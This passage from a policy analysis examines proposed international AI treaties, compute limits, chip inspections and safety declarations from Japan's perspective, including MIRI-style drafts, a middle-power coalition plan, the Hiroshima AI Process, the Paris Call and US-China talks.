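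That estimate seems reasonable, because it is much easier to catch up with developers who have stopped. Noetra, Japan's main model project, is no threat to the leaders while they keep improving, but it could matter a great deal during a pause. If the leaders stopped today, matching their best models might take 3 × 10²⁷ calculations with present methods. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the calculations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third each year. By June 2028, when Noetra plans to open its data centre, matching those models would take about a fifth as many calculations, and the centre's 27,500 chips could finish them in roughly two to five months. The starting figure is only an assumption, however, experiments would use more compute, and methods would improve more slowly if the leading companies had stopped looking for better ones.

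Noetra could do this only if it got its chips. An agreement therefore needs the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI compute, to stop their own developers. It also needs the countries in the chip supply chain, mainly Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, to refuse to supply anyone who wants to take the superpowers' place. Most other countries matter much less, at least while training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips.

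A country outside the agreement could benefit from researchers as well as chips. MIRI points out that few people know how to advance frontier AI, so a handful of them moving there could help the country a lot. Companies there could also undercut competitors that had to pay for inspections. MIRI's proposed remedies include banning imports of AI services from such countries and threatening to arrest researchers who go abroad to do banned work.

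MIRI says that partial membership is "not a deal-breaker", but also that one careless project anywhere could undo everyone else's restraint. These claims are hard to reconcile. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, MIRI's main model for an AI agreement, has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has survived those four failures, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it would not survive one failure of an AI agreement. Control of the chip supply would therefore have to work much better than control of uranium has.

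### A treaty that begins with the superpowers

Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that made decisions only when both agreed. A technical body would run inspections and propose changes to the rules, and either government could veto its actions. Other countries would join as ordinary members. The council could invite some of them to its discussions or give them seats later.

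The rules depend on how many calculations a developer uses to train a model:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ to train an existing model further | Banned |

These limits are strict enough that nobody could train a new model even on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. MacAskill's plan for a joint project would require permission only at a level a thousand times higher.

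Limits on training alone wouldn't be enough. If better methods kept cutting the calculations needed to a third each year, then after a little over four years a run of 10²² calculations, which needs no permission, would produce a model as good as one that takes 10²⁴ now. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but think the alternative would eventually be monitoring people's home computers.

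Inspectors would mostly check chips. Each member would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared site. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the 10²² limit and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a small hidden cluster couldn't easily break the main rule. At the declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the work to check whether the owner had described it honestly. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

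Scher and colleagues say in their draft that intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 H100 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. For the small sites, they would rely on sales records, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

Countries outside the coalition could not buy AI chips or the machines for making them, though they might still rent supervised chips inside it. If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks, and as a last resort a military strike on the project. A member that wanted to leave would first have to give 12 months' notice and help neutralise its large chip clusters.

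Taiwan needs special treatment because China would object if it signed as a state. The draft suggests copying an existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan isn't a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under an agreement that also involves the United States.

### What Japan would give up

Japan would be an ordinary member with no vote on the council, and the treaty would end much of the AI work Japan now funds. Noetra's planned centre could reach the 10²⁴ limit in three to seven hours. The technical body could make exceptions for self-driving cars and other specialised uses, which might save part of Japan's plan for physical AI, but Noetra intends to build a general model first. Sakana AI's attempt to make AI improve itself is close to the kind of research the draft is meant to stop.

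Japan would also lose control of its most useful exports. Members could sell machines for making AI chips, even to each other, only if the United States and China both agreed. For example, Tokyo Electron would need Beijing's permission to equip an AI chip factory in South Korea. Giving China this veto would be a reversal for Japan, which has restricted exports of such machines since 2023, largely to hold China back.

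In return, Japan would be safer from an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory, and it would no longer have to count on the United States winning. That may well be a good trade for a country that can't win the race anyway. It would be better still if the council gave Japan a vote on equipment sales, and the Americans would have some reason to agree, because the chip controls couldn't work without Japanese cooperation.

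The history of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is another reason to offer that vote. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent because it made the leading naval powers scrap ships they already had. Japan, one of its five members, accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. The limits lapsed two years later. Modern Japan is a very different country, but the episode shows that a third power can later reject unequal terms it accepted when it signed.

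### How the superpower treaty could fail

Neither superpower has shown any intention of signing such an agreement, which is the most obvious problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and count on both countries' leaders becoming much more worried. Even then, each government would have to prefer a joint halt to winning alone. Katzke and Futerman think a government that cares mainly about survival would prefer the halt, but neither government cares only about survival.

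The council could also do little if one of its own members cheated, since China and the United States could each block a ruling against itself. Each would have to rely on its own spies, sanctions and weapons, much as it does today, although inspectors would make cheating easier to spot.

A treaty based on the draft would also now need stricter rules for running models than the draft contains. The draft would stop people from training dangerous models, but Scher and colleagues warned in November 2025 that if such models already existed, governments would have to control how people ran them too. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies. Even under a treaty, people would keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

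### A treaty that begins without them

The researchers who named the "Vassal's Wager" think middle powers shouldn't wait for the United States and China. They propose a treaty that countries such as Japan, Canada and the members of the European Union could start themselves. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both world GDP and world population.

The GDP requirement would be easier to meet than the population requirement. The European Union and Japan together produce slightly more than 20% of the world's GDP but have only about 7% of its population. Adding Britain, Canada and South Korea would raise the population share to about 9%. India alone has almost 18%, so a coalition of India, Japan and the EU would easily meet both requirements. Without India, the rich democracies would need roughly the combined population of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Japan's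 AI dialogue with India could therefore matter more to such a treaty than its talks with France or the agreement Takaichi reached with the German chancellor in October 2026 (News On Japan, *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*).

For limits and inspections, the members could adopt the rules in Scher and colleagues' draft. The plan's own contribution is a way to put pressure on countries that refuse to accept them:

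- From the start, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them.
- If an outsider crossed agreed red lines in AI research, members would impose heavier penalties together, from targeted sanctions to a complete economic boycott.
- In an extreme case, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

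Acting together would spread any retaliation across the coalition, and publishing the red lines in advance would let outsiders know what to expect. The designers hope that the treaty would grow as staying out became more expensive. Eventually one superpower might join to direct the boycott at the other, which would then have little choice but to join too.

Japan's hold on chip supplies would make it one of the most valuable members, but it would also be one of the most exposed. Import restrictions would cut Japanese banks and ministries off from American models, as the US order did in June 2026, but Japan would be imposing the cutoff on itself and it would last much longer. The treaty's limits would prevent Japan from training a replacement, so it would have to rely on open-weight models it already had. The right to self-defence would also be awkward for Japan, because its constitution renounces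 war and its defence depends on one of the states it would be threatening.

The United States could try to split the coalition by dealing with its members separately. It could offer Japan secure access to AI, or threaten to reconsider its military support, and then make Canada a different offer. The treaty's designers have suggested heavy penalties for members that leave, but admit that member governments must be deeply convinced that superintelligence would be disastrous for them. Otherwise, a good enough American offer would break up the coalition. Leaders in Washington or Beijing might also accept enormous economic losses to reach superintelligence if they thought it was two to five years away.

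Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* also argues that building a working safety system now falls to middle powers, but it recommends that they work closely with Silicon Valley. That is far more realistic for Japan than a boycott. The coalition plan would require governments to threaten Washington over research that hasn't yet hurt anyone, when they won't threaten it over access to a chatbot. The plan might become plausible after a serious accident, and members could prepare by agreeing on red lines and inspection methods without starting the sanctions.

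### What Japan has already organised

Japan's main contribution to international AI rules, the Hiroshima AI Process, is much less strict than either treaty. The G7 countries launched it in May 2023, while Japan held the presidency, and that October they agreed on 11 principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Developers who follow the code look for risks before and after they release a model, protect it from theft, report its limitations and help people recognise AI-generated content.

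Since February 2025, developers have been able to report on how they follow the code by filling in a questionnaire from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which publishes the answers. The questionnaire's seven parts cover subjects such as how a company identifies risks, secures its models, handles incidents and pays for safety research. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as NEC, NTT and SoftBank, but no Chinese developers. More than 50 countries support the process through a "Friends Group", which doesn't include China.

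The reports let outsiders compare companies' procedures, and a company may be embarrassed to break a public promise. But nobody checks the answers, and a developer can leave out whatever it likes or not report at all. The code wasn't designed to slow developers down and can't do so. It sets no level of danger at which training has to stop.

Japan's AI Safety Institute has similar limits. It can't demand a model from a foreign company or block a release, and Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate problems and offer guidance but sets no fines. The government set up the institute in February 2024 inside a public agency for information technology, to coordinate the work of several ministries. It has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It belongs to an international network of such institutes that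 includes the American and British ones.

The institute would still be useful if the superpowers ever agreed to a halt. Inspectors would need tested methods for telling whether a model was dangerous, and many countries would trust a Japanese result more than an American or a Chinese one. The institute could develop these methods now if American developers gave it early access to their models.

### Did Japan sign the Paris Call?

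On 9 November 2026 France hosted a meeting on AI safety, which Prime Minister Takaichi joined online. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that she warned of cyberattacks and loss of control, called international cooperation essential and said that Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon. Official sources disagree about whether Japan signed the meeting's declaration, the Paris Call.

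The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including Sakana AI, and noted that others could still sign. The next morning, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, but left out Sakana AI. The following day, Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026), on a German site about Japan, reported that Japan's prime minister, Takaichi, had not signed.

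Japan probably signed a little later than the first six signatories. The Canadian government said its list was still changing, and the Dutch list is newer. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French president's version, also both name "verification" among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian copy does not. Ziegler may have relied on the earlier Canadian list. But Sakana AI's absence suggests a mistake in one of the lists, and Jiji's report doesn't mention a signature, so a statement from the Japanese government would be better evidence.

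Signing the Paris Call would have required little of Japan. The signatories promise to develop common ways of testing frontier models, publish results that aren't sensitive and warn each other about serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut their models down, including during training and internal use, which is more specific than most such declarations. The text requires outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and each country's own authorities choose the safety standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak. The text sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

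### A year to write a global framework

Two weeks later, on 23 November, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres went further, calling on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

The UN has a big advantage over the G7 and the Paris group because both the United States and China belong to it. It also has a scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. But the General Assembly can't bind states to a treaty they haven't joined, and either superpower can veto a Security Council resolution. In September 2025 a White House official told the Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Secretary-General Guterres leaves office at the end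 of December 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all the persuading.

A year might be enough to agree on a framework for reporting accidents and sharing test methods, because much of the text already exists in the Hiroshima code and the Paris Call. Limits on training are very unlikely to be agreed in that time. The Secretary-General's call would be most useful for bringing China into arrangements that Japan and its partners have so far made without it.

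### Proposals from inside the leading companies

Some of the people calling for a slowdown work for the leading AI companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let people "deliberately pace" AI development once AI was doing much of the work.

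The letter's signatories asked for tools that would let American companies and their foreign competitors slow down together, rather than asking American companies to stop alone. These tools would have to include some way for rivals to check on each other. Including competitors makes the letter easier to support than a pause, but it also means that nothing would slow down until the tools existed and other countries agreed to use them.

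Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the American government to act sooner. In June he called for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control or automate AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law requiring frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block dangerous training, and a developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

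An American law would not slow Chinese developers. Anthropic argues that democracies should protect their large advantage in compute, which would let American companies be careful and still stay ahead.

The plan's testing rules should cost little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety laws under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. If American developers could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, the laws would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

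The waiting period could shrink the American lead by much more. If an American company produced two much stronger models a year and waited two or three months each time, it would lose four to six months a year. At worst, the present lead of four to eight months would disappear in eight months to two years. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with their older models while they waited, and Chinese developers who learn from American releases would also get those later. Still, repeated waits would eventually require either tighter export controls or a similar rule in China.

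Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports a different objection from David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump, who called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer can, and a wait that applies to everyone tends to preserve the companies' current ranking.

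But the objection doesn't show that the rules are bad. The law would apply to frontier developers, who can afford an evaluator if they can afford to train a frontier model. A company that mainly wanted protection from rivals would have little reason to invite the government to block its own training runs. The best way to limit capture would be for people outside the companies to write the tests and decide who passes. Foreign testers, including Japan's, could help because they have no stake in which American company wins.

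### Talks between the United States and China

Every plan for lasting limits on AI eventually needs the United States and China to talk to each other. They have agreed before, when President Biden and President Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was sensible, but neither side offered any way to check it.

The "joint guardrails" that President Trump announced after meeting Xi in November 2026 could be the next step. The two governments haven't published an agreement, a list of subjects or a date for further talks, so the phrase could mean anything from a telephone hotline to limits on training. Trump plainly thought the subject was worth raising, which was hard to expect from the previous year's speeches about the AI race.

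A modest agreement would fit the path that MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty lays out. That path starts with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, while each country begins counting its own chips. Officials would then set up secure lines of communication and warn each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits and jointly test ways to verify them only after those steps. If the guardrails include advance warning of large training runs, they would go further than the Hiroshima process or the Paris Call.

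Japan had no part in the summit, which also included President Vladimir Putin of Russia. Japan Today's *Trump briefs Takaichi on trilateral summit with Xi, Putin* reports that Trump told Takaichi about it afterwards in a 20-minute conversation. Such a briefing may be enough while the guardrails are only words. If the superpowers decide to limit chips, they will need Japanese manufacturers to cooperate, and Japan's government would be wise to state its terms before they finish writing the agreement.
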